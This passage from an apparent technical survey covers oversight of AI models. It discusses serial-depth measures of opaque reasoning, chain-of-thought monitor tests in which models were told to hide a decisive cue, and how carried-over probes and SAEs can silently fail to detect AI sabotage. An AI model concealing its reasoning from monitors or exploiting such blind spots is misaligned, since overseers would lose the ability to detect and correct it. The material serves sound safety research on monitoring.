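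Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, four that it loops and two at the end, so r loops give it an effective depth of 2 + 4r + 2 layers. With 32 loops, its 8 layers act like 132. The user can raise the number of loops after training, and 64 loops would give 260 layers. The weights alone therefore don't determine how deep such a model is. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the greatest depth a developer uses in practice.

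Depth can keep growing even when the number of loops per token is limited. Geiping and colleagues also describe a variant in which different loops share the stored data that attention reads. An early loop on one token can then read what a late loop computed for the previous token and continue from there. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as it would in a recurrent network with no parallel shortcut.

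### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways of deciding. The first, which requires a trained model, is to test whether somebody can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, as Guan and colleagues' evaluations do for the chain of thought. The second is to ask what training optimised that point to do. If it was mainly to imitate human writing, people can probably understand the result, but there is no clear threshold at which other training goals become too strong for this to hold.

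Sheffield and colleagues turned the second approach into a stricter rule. They call a point natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code, images and audio as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with an obvious function, such as an end-of-text marker.
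- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different type of data.

They also rule out backpropagation through the tokens. Training must not treat a token as a continuous quantity and adjust it towards whatever helps the next step, because such small adjustments need not correspond to any change in meaning that a person would recognise.

The condition about different types of data closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to translate a model's vectors into long passages of text and another to translate the text back into vectors. Every step of reasoning would then pass through text, but if the translation were nearly perfect, the text would only encode the vectors.

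NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth, is the length of the longest path that avoids all natural-language-rooted points. Sheffield and colleagues also changed the circuit. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates replaces the polynomial limit, which strictly makes sense only for a whole family of networks of increasing size. For the smallest Gemma 3 model they arrive at 1,954 steps instead of 4,490. The model is the same, but the new gates can merge several operations into one, and the calculation also runs some normalisation in parallel with other work. For a standard transformer, a good approximation is

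NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Doubling the number of layers doubles this number, but doubling the width of the vectors adds only four steps per layer.

A developer can work out NLS depth before training, because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Sheffield and colleagues considered also requiring the chain of thought to stay legible, but developers could check this only after training. The requirement would also give developers a reason to train the model to write text that looks legible, which might make the text a less faithful record of the model's reasoning.

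Under this rule Coconut has a high depth, because its vectors lie outside the vocabulary and training backpropagates through them.

An abstract token vocabulary has the same effect, although it looks more like text. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), the model reasons in invented tokens with labels such as T, C and F. Each token is discrete and carries only a few bits, so a rule that only limited the flow of information would allow them. Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because pre-training never gave them a human meaning.

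Full-bandwidth transformers are a less obvious case because they still write ordinary text. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine each sampled token with the final vector of the previous run and use the result as the next input. They stress that the total serial depth still grows as O(TL) for T tokens and L layers. In an ordinary transformer, however, that long chain has to pass through the tokens. Here it can pass through the vectors instead, even if the tokens are still rooted in natural language. The opaque part therefore grows from one run to as many runs as there are tokens, while the total depth stays about the same.

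This is also the kind of trade the efficiency argument predicts. The change adds less than 1% to the computation per token. At 1 billion parameters, full-bandwidth models matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) goes further by letting layers throughout the network read what deeper layers computed at the previous position.

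The two groups disagree about token superpositions, in which a model feeds back a weighted mixture of several possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixture as readable because it is made of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw such mixtures in pre-training. Over a thousand reasoning steps, this choice changes the depth by a factor of a thousand. Similarly, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released model's depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't.

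Most architectures in use today are far from these disputed cases. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source chain-of-thought model with an NLS depth above 17,000. If current trends continue, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double it in a single redesign. OpenAI's chief scientist has already used depth to reassure people about GPT-6 Astra. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did their work, wants companies to adopt depth as a baseline measure in published policies.

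### What the number leaves out

The published figures are upper bounds. A low one shows that the model can't carry out a long opaque chain, but a high one may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit, so comparisons between models can mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for a dense Gemma 3 model of similar active size. They concluded that mixtures of experts are probably shallower, but their mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers (28, against 48 in the dense model). When Engels and colleagues ran the program on Gemma 4, it gave 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and only 13,750 for a larger dense model.

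Some steps also matter less than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, at about 100 steps each time, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each run works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly carry out hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call the model's high NLS depth a flaw in their definition. They would like companies that keep a model's architecture secret to report its depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, calculating both in the same way.

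Depth also doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel. A wider network can evaluate more possibilities in the same number of steps. A group of AI agents that exchange vectors could do far more hidden computation than one agent working alone, even if the longest chain of steps were hardly any longer. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any system whose parts communicate without readable tokens. Training can also teach a model to fit several steps of written reasoning into one run, which removes those steps from the text without changing the depth. Tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought would detect this, but only after training, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out the ability.

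If training turns the chain of thought into a private shorthand, NLS depth doesn't change either, because the tokens still started out as natural language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' broader definition allows such text to be counted as unreadable. They suggest paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model still performs as well. If it does worse, it may have been relying on something in the text that people can't see, although unfamiliar wording can also hurt performance on its own.

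Low depth forces a model to write down long reasoning, but the text can still leave out the real reasons for a decision that takes only a few steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models that needed their chain of thought to succeed struggled to evade a monitor. Using a hint requires much less computation. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), models received a decisive cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it. A model scored 100% if the monitor flagged at least as many correct answers as the cue could account for.

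More loops sometimes made the text less revealing. When the researchers told a small looped model to conceal the cue, its score on logic puzzles fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight, although scores on five of the eight kinds of task stayed fairly stable. But models without loops also left the cue out. Without instructions to conceal it, six of them averaged between 67% and 77%, while a looped model of comparable size averaged 81%. When told to conceal the cue, none of the six scored above 50% on science questions.

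## Experiments that carry a finished tool from one transformer to another

When a developer replaces a model with one that is built differently, the old probes and SAEs rarely work on the new one. The developer could rebuild every tool from labelled examples, but it takes less work to run both models on the same text, learn how the old model's vectors map to the new model's, and use that mapping to translate the finished tools. Duan repaired probes this way between versions of a single model. Other researchers have tried it between models that differ in width, number of layers and training data, which is closer to what a redesign would involve.

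### Do different models store information in the same way?

Translation can work only if both models organise information in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, despite differences in architecture and training data. If that is right, people could probably still map a redesigned model's vectors onto the old model's.

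Part of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis came from scores that measure how similar two networks' representations are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that simply making networks deeper or wider can raise these scores. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same examples close together, but not at the same distances. Matching neighbours aren't enough for a linear probe, which depends on one direction having the same meaning across many examples. Developers therefore can't infer from the hypothesis alone whether a probe will carry over, and researchers have to test the tools directly.

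### How a transfer map works

A transfer map is a function that turns one model's activations into another's. Researchers run the same prompts through models A and B, record a vector from each, and look for a matrix W and an offset b that make h_A·W + b as close as possible to h_B. Nobody has to label the prompts. Since W can have millions of entries, an unrestricted fit would also pick up noise, so most of these studies use ridge regression, which minimises

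(sum of squared errors) + λ · (sum of the squared entries of W).

The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small unless the data give a strong reason to make them larger.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, for example to make its answers more positive. To carry a steering direction δ from A to B, researchers multiply it by W. The map's offset cancels because a direction is the difference between two points. Researchers can also use A's original probe on B by first turning B's vectors into A's with a second map.

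Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared carried probes with carried steering directions in three models from different families, using maps fitted on Wikipedia sentences. Carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUC of 0.95, a carried probe that kept 85% of the part above 0.5 would have an AUC of 0.88. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is encouraging for monitors, which only need to read activations, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

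### Eleven models and 110 pairs

The largest controlled test is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and carried tools in both directions between every two of them, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They tested three tools:

- A refusal direction, which is the average vector for 128 harmful instructions minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
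- A correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions, which scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. The tests used ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.
- A sentiment probe, built from 100 labelled reviews, which classifies a review as positive or negative.

For refusal and correctness they report recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

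recovery = (carried tool − no tool) / (target's own tool − no tool).

Gemma-2-27B, for instance, answers 64% of the ARC questions correctly without a tool and 89% with its own correctness direction. If a direction carried over from another model raised its accuracy to 76.5%, recovery would be 50%. Recovery is negative if the model is less accurate with the carried tool than with no tool.

The results depended mainly on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map. They fitted the general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. For other versions, they added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool is used on, such as harmful and harmless instructions for the refusal direction. Sentiment results are given as accuracy, and the target models' own probes averaged 89.5%.

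| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions plus the tool's own kind of prompt | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Grade-school maths only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
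| No map (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The random directions were as large as the real ones but had almost no effect on refusal, so the carried direction wasn't just disrupting the model. In one example, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B and asked it to name three jobs related to computer programming. The model answered as usual with the general map, but with the additional prompts it refused in the same words it used under its own refusal direction.

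Very few additional prompts were enough for refusal. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovery averaged 102%, and 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%. A figure above 100% means the carried direction did slightly better than the target's own at the strength tested. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%. Correctness improved more gradually. On ARC, recovery was 43% with 10 additional questions from each dataset, 77% with 50 and 88% with 200.

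The general map did poorly on ARC even though its training data included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained only the question, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, so the map was trained on the wrong kind of vector.

Size and family mattered much less. A refusal direction from Llama's 1-billion-parameter model recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter model, and average recovery was the same between families as within them. The exception was ARC, where the two smallest models were unreliable sources and their own correctness directions had hardly helped them.

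### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how well the map's training data cover the tool. Suppose that two models correspond linearly, so that for any prompt the target's vector is y = xA + b plus some noise, where x is the source's vector. If the tool is δ in the source model, the target's own version is then δA. Now let X contain the source vectors from the map's training prompts, one per row, with their average subtracted. On average, ridge regression gives

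W = S·A, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

The carried tool is therefore δSA instead of δA. The map translates correctly, but S distorts the tool first. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that remains after this distortion:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖.

The eigenvectors of XᵀX are the axes along which the training prompts spread, and each axis's eigenvalue s is the sum of the prompts' squared distances from their average along that axis. S multiplies the tool's component along each axis by s/(s + λ), which is close to 1 where the prompts spread widely and close to 0 where they spread little.

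In a two-dimensional model with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and a penalty of 10, the two factors are 100/110 ≈ 0.91 and 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

| Tool of length 1 | After multiplying by S | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Along the wide axis: (1, 0) | (0.91, 0) | 0.91 |
| Along the thin axis: (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 |
| Halfway between: (0.71, 0.71) | (0.64, 0.06) | 0.65 |

The tool along the thin axis loses 91% of its length. In this idealised case it still points the right way, so a developer could in principle stretch it back to full length. But a real map also contains noise, and stretching the tool by a factor of 11 would magnify the noise too. The halfway tool started at 45 degrees to the wide axis and ends up less than 6 degrees from it, so it now measures mostly the wrong thing, and stretching it would not correct its direction.

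A few well-chosen prompts can fix both. Suppose eight harmful prompts are added 2 units from the average in one direction along the thin axis, and eight harmless ones 2 units in the other. The axis's eigenvalue then increases by 16 × 2² = 64, to 65, and its factor rises from 0.09 to 65/75 ≈ 0.87.

Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery tended to be higher when coverage was higher, with rank correlations of about 0.7 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, the relationship was almost a threshold. Average recovery was 99% in runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 and 4% in runs with a score below 0.8. The average score was 0.46 for the maths-only map, 0.88 for the general map and 0.995 with the additional prompts.

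The same account explains why earlier maps between language models failed on new subjects. A map that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on one subject area usually predicted vectors from another area worse than guessing that area's average vector. One map fitted on all nine areas did about as well as nine specialised maps.

However, the coverage score comes almost entirely from the source model, and the target affects it only through the choice of λ. The score can therefore show that the map lacks data, but it can't confirm that the new model has anything corresponding to the tool, because the derivation assumes that it does. Among refusal runs that used the same general map, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would work well. After a redesign, a low score would be a good reason to distrust a carried tool, but a high one would not be enough to trust it. A developer could also check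 how well the map predicts the new model's vectors on the prompts that define the tool. This check needs no labels either, and it tracked recovery about as well as coverage did.

### Why rare dangerous behaviour is the hard case

Examples that trigger refusal are easy to collect. Armstrong and colleagues took their harmful instructions from five public collections, and a model reacts to such instructions as soon as it processes them. But a developer who wants to detect an AI system sabotaging a research project might have only a handful of real examples, or none. Ordinary text would vary little along the direction that separates sabotage from honest work, so a map fitted on ordinary text would fail to carry over most of the probe.

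This failure would be silent because the carried probe would still score every request, and its scores would probably indicate little sabotage, as the developer expects. The map would also pass a check on ordinary text. Calculating the coverage score before deployment could expose the problem.

Staged examples are a possible remedy, since similar prompts from other datasets recovered 73 to 88% of the refusal and ARC effects. But if a developer used staged sabotage both to build the probe and to fit the map, the coverage score would apply only to staged sabotage, and could be close to 1 even if real sabotage looked different inside the model. Small samples are also risky, because the worst run with 16 prompts of each kind recovered only 44% of refusal steering.

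If labelled examples are available, building a new tool is often just as good. A refusal direction built directly in the target from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the carried one, so carrying it saved no work. Carrying a direction was more useful for correctness, where the carried ARC direction was worth about 25 labelled questions in the target model. A carried probe could save the most work when the labels describe what a model did, such as whether its answer was correct, because those labels have to be collected again when the model changes. Labels that describe a prompt, such as "harmful", remain valid.

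*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests such labels with a method that needs no fitted map. Bakker and Louizos describe each example by the angles between its vector and the vectors of several hundred shared reference examples, or anchors. With 300 anchors, each example becomes 300 numbers whatever the model's width, so a probe trained on one model's numbers can be used on another's. They also join the vectors from all the layers into one before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match the old model's layers to the new one's. This would help after a redesign that adds or removes layers.

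Carried probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC on average, but some losses were large. On TruthfulQA, probes had to predict the correct answer from the model's state before it replied. Probes trained on the target model itself had an AUC of 0.891, while carried probes had 0.725, keeping only 58% of the above-chance AUC. The carried probes therefore missed much of the information in the target model's state.

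### Studies in which less carried over

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got much weaker results. Syed trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each from a different family, on insecure code. The models began inserting code into answers to questions unrelated to programming, and subtracting a single activation direction in each model reduced this behaviour. Syed then used ridge regression to map each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 mapped directions also had a large effect, and one cut the number of affected answers from 70 to 27 out of 115.

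But each of the six failed at least one control, because a random or otherwise unrelated direction had at least half as much effect as the carried one. Syed concludes that the carried directions probably disturbed the target model generally rather than acting on the misalignment. These results may differ from Armstrong and colleagues' partly because the two tests measure different things. Almost any disturbance might stop a model from adding stray code, but a random push is unlikely to make it politely refuse a harmless request. Syed's maps also used only 115 prompts and read the final layer, where Armstrong and colleagues' maps were less accurate than in the middle layers. Reading worked better than steering here too. Carried directions separated normal from misaligned activations with 77 to 90% accuracy in five pairs from different families, although accuracy in one other pair was 23%.

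Agarwal (2026) carried steering directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, steering worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Their own two smallest targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, don't fit this pattern, since refusal recovery was 97% and 102%. Agarwal's evidence is also statistically weak. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that carried directions had the desired effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for the baseline, but their advantage was not significant (p = 0.14).

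Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had more success. They carried directions between models for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters. They trained each map on data from the task itself, so good coverage may explain the result.

A tool can also transfer to much larger models. *VERS* (2026) reports that a direction that shortens the output of a 1.7-billion-parameter model also worked when mapped into models of 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, where it reduced the number of tokens by 30 to 35%. A random direction sent through the same maps made the output longer. The two largest models are mixtures of experts, so the direction still worked after at least one architectural change that engineers make for efficiency.

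### Reusing sparse autoencoders

An SAE is harder to carry over than a single direction because it contains thousands of them. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted two maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, one each way. They could then map a vector from the larger model into the smaller one, apply the smaller model's SAE and map the result back. Folding these steps into the SAE's weights gives a new SAE for the larger model.

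The carried SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, partly because the larger model's vectors have more dimensions. If the old vectors have 2,000 dimensions and the new ones have 3,000, a carried SAE can detect features in at most 2,000 of the 3,000, and it misses anything the model stores only in the rest. A redesign that widened the vectors would cause the same problem. Still, training the carried SAEs further on the larger model took 30 to 50% less compute than starting from scratch. Chen and colleagues also carried directions that make a model answer in a particular language, and these worked better for common languages than for rare ones. This fits the coverage account, because a map fitted on general internet text would cover rare languages poorly.

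Pruning is a milder change, made purely for efficiency, that removes some of a model's weights but keeps its layers and vector widths. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and MLP modules of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They used Wanda, which removes the weights that contribute least, judged by their size and the strength of their inputs. In the middle of the pruned Gemma model, the original SAE still explained 86.7% of the variation in the residual stream, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. The gap was wider for the attention module's output, at 80.2% against 85.9%.

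The pruning method matters, however. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an official SAE to Gemma 3 1B, where it left 1.1% of the variation unexplained before pruning. This rose to 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights. After a simpler method removed the half with the smallest values, it was 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. An auditor using the old SAE might take that drop to mean that the model was simpler, when in fact the SAE had stopped detecting some features.

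Standard performance tests may not catch such damage. Engineers usually judge a compressed model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, or by its accuracy on tasks. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) ran one frozen SAE on the original and quantized versions of a model and found that the SAE's features can deteriorate even when perplexity remains acceptable. A search that ranked compressed models by perplexity could therefore select one that damaged the SAE's features. Quantization did little harm to most of Duan's probes, so an update that is safe for one tool may not be safe for another.

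### How similar the tested models were

All 11 of Armstrong and colleagues' models are transformers with a single residual stream running through every layer, and people designed all of them to predict text. This makes it fairly natural to match the middle of one model with the middle of another. With a looped model, a developer would also have to decide which pass to match. With a recurrent or state-space network, they would have to decide whether to read the running state instead.

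Even among these similar models, matching layers at the usual depth sometimes failed. The researchers steered most models halfway through their layers, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's own refusal direction had no effect there at any strength. At three-quarters of the depth, it made the model refuse every harmless prompt. The researchers knew to steer at a later layer because they had built and tested the target model's own direction, which a developer relying on a tool carried over from another model would not have done.

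None of these studies includes a model that an AI system designed. Their success may come from a general tendency of capable networks to converge, or just from the many design choices that today's transformers share. These explanations imply different results for a radical redesign, and experiments on ordinary transformers can't show which is right.

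## Experiments that rebuild the methods in networks that are not transformers

If a finished tool doesn't transfer to a new architecture, a developer can still use the same method to build another, as long as the new network contains something the method can analyze. Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks, hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention, and mixtures of experts.

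### Storing the past in a fixed-size state

Each attention layer of a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. To process a new token, the layer compares a query vector with all the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the values. The stored keys and values, called the cache, grow with the text, so longer texts take more memory and computation.

The running state of a recurrent layer, by contrast, has a fixed size. In Mamba-2, a later version of the state-space model Mamba, the state is a matrix m, and at each token the layer calculates

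m_t = a_t · m_{t−1} + B_t x_tᵀ and y_t = m_tᵀ C_t,

where x_t is the value to store, B_t is its key, C_t is the query, y_t is what the layer reads out, and a_t is a factor that makes older entries fade. Suppose the layer has stored "garden" under a key for Alice and "kitchen" under a key for Bob. If the keys are at right angles, a query that matches Alice's key returns only "garden". If they overlap, it returns a mixture. With a_t = 0.99, an entry fades to 37% of its original strength after 100 tokens. RWKV updates its state by a different rule.

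Some transformer methods cannot be applied directly to recurrent layers. In transformers, researchers often inspect attention patterns, the weights that show which earlier tokens a layer drew on, or replace the cached entry for a single token to see what changes. A recurrent layer blends earlier tokens into one total instead of caching an entry for each, though in Mamba-2 researchers can calculate a rough substitute for the attention weights from the keys, queries and fading factors. Mamba and RWKV do keep a residual stream, so researchers can still use probes, SAEs and the logit lens on them.

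### Methods that worked at once

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test of whether interpretability tools built for transformers also work on recurrent networks. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, they rebuilt three kinds of tool on Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared them with the same tools on transformers.

For the probes, the researchers trained a Mamba model and a transformer of similar size to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then fitted linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The simplest probes, which use the difference between the average vectors for true and false answers, had an AUC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A detector that looked for unusual patterns in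 the probe scores had slightly lower AUCs on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

The tuned lens also worked. Its predictions improved from layer to layer and were better than the logit lens's at every depth. But the Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. As a result, the lens returned the input token instead of a prediction in the earliest layers, which someone used to other models could misread.

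Steering had somewhat weaker effects in Mamba than in the comparable transformer. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in the transformer, and some behaviours, such as sycophancy, hardly changed in either. Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. This worked, but combining it with ordinary steering added little. None of the three methods needed redesigning, but they did not try to trace circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation.

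SAEs also work on Mamba's residual stream, and they find many of the same features as in a transformer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They trained an SAE after every layer of both models, ran a million tokens through them, and looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with each Pythia feature. To interpret the result, they repeated the search under easier conditions:

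| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from new SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features from a Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Features from Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the same architecture lowered the correlation by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. Individual neurons barely matched between the two models. The features that matched best were mostly simple ones, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, while features for complex ideas typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Oversight depends more on complex features, such as one for deception, and the high average is weaker evidence of how well these match.

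Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) later drew a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, they reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a Pythia feature, counting two features as aligned if they were active together on more than 35% of the tokens where either was active. They chose that threshold after seeing that the scores ran from 23% to 41%, and they had no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would overlap by 38% and count as aligned. Good SAE features are active on far fewer tokens, but without a baseline nobody can tell how much of the overlap is due to chance. The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

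Using SAEs with different dimensions can distort comparisons between architectures. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) originally reported 283 features that responded selectively to market conditions in Mamba and 170 in a transformer. With SAEs of matching dimensions, the counts were 115 and 20, and the original figures were withdrawn.

A method that copies vectors in the residual stream also worked without changes in hybrid models. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, a model must first work out that the owner is Alice. The researchers copied the vector at the final token of one story into a second story that put Alice somewhere else, and checked whether the model answered with her location in the second story.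 Repeating this at every layer let them follow the intermediate result through twelve models, including ordinary transformers and hybrids. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with 52 layers, the four attention layers accounted for 95% of the step that turns "Alice" into a place.

### Methods that worked after redesign

Mamba has no attention heads, so finding its circuits required a different search. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that continues a repeated sequence by predicting B after A B … A. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B, and a later head uses it to find B when A appears again. The researchers replaced parts of Mamba's recurrent state and of the short convolution that feeds it, and found a similar algorithm centred on layer 17. But Mamba stored the pair A B at the token after B, so a researcher who looked for it at B, as in a transformer,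 would have missed it.

The recurrent state also needed a new kind of SAE. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer used in the Qwen3.5 models, each token adds a matrix to the state, formed by multiplying a key by a value. An ordinary SAE can treat the whole state as one long vector, but its features may mix material from several tokens, so researchers can't cleanly swap a feature with a single token's contribution to test the effect. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduces an SAE whose features are each a key multiplied by a value, the same form as the model's own updates. Each feature takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 16,384.

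Young tested the features by replacing one update in a model's state with the matching feature and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. Replacing the update changed the predictions less than deleting it did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, and at 88.1% in a small Mamba-2 model, though doing better than deletion is a fairly low bar. When Young tried the same recipe on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, the replacements did no better than chance. Fewer than 1% of individual features reappeared when Young trained the SAE again from a different random start, so people would have to redo almost all the labels.

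In hybrids, researchers must also work out what each kind of memory does. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrids read a passage, then erased either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up specific items from the passage with only the attention cache, and none with only the recurrent state. The pattern reversed for instructions about how to answer. When the passage included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal compliance with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the attention cache. A model with only the cache could correctly name French as the requested language and still answer in English.

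Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in an unnatural condition, so the researchers also combined the attention cache from one passage with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of answers, the facts came from the passage that supplied the attention cache and the language came from the passage that supplied the recurrent state. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5, where attention contributed more to retrieving facts and the recurrent layers more to general text prediction.

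The recurrent state also carried most of the effect of an assigned persona. A tool that examined only attention could track which facts a hybrid model looked up but miss the persona's influence on how it responded. A probe on the residual stream might still detect the persona, since the recurrent layers write their output there.

Hybrids also differ in how they divide work between attention and recurrent layers. Kale and colleagues swapped two people's locations in the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the new location by 1.3 to 2.7, although in normal operation it didn't change which answer ranked first. Those layers can therefore retrieve facts themselves, at least weakly. Afendulev and colleagues did not detect this in their experiments on two other models.

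Neither the architecture nor the training data explained which hybrids did this. Nvidia made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning a model with 12 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. The smaller model retrieved facts from its late recurrent layers, but the original showed no sign of doing so. A change made for efficiency may therefore have altered where the model retrieves facts, in a way that nobody could have predicted from a diagram of its layers.

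### Mixtures of experts and comparisons between models

Mixtures of experts are transformers with a small router added to each layer. The router uses the current token's vector to choose a few of many separate networks, called experts, to process it. These models keep the residual stream, so probes and SAEs can be trained on it as usual. Understanding the router took longer, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes these models as still poorly understood mechanistically, even though Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini use the design.

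In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that an expert in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b handles a collection of mostly unrelated topics. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. The features fell into 11.3 groups on average. They would all have fallen into one group if each expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if they had been random. This explains why researchers had struggled to match each expert to one subject, such as medicine or mathematics, as they had expected to.

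Lasy and colleagues then generated explanations listing several topics for each expert, and asked a language model to use them to predict when the router would choose that expert. These explanations scored 0.49, clearly better than the 0.30 for explanations based on which words went to which expert, but they still left much of the routing unexplained.

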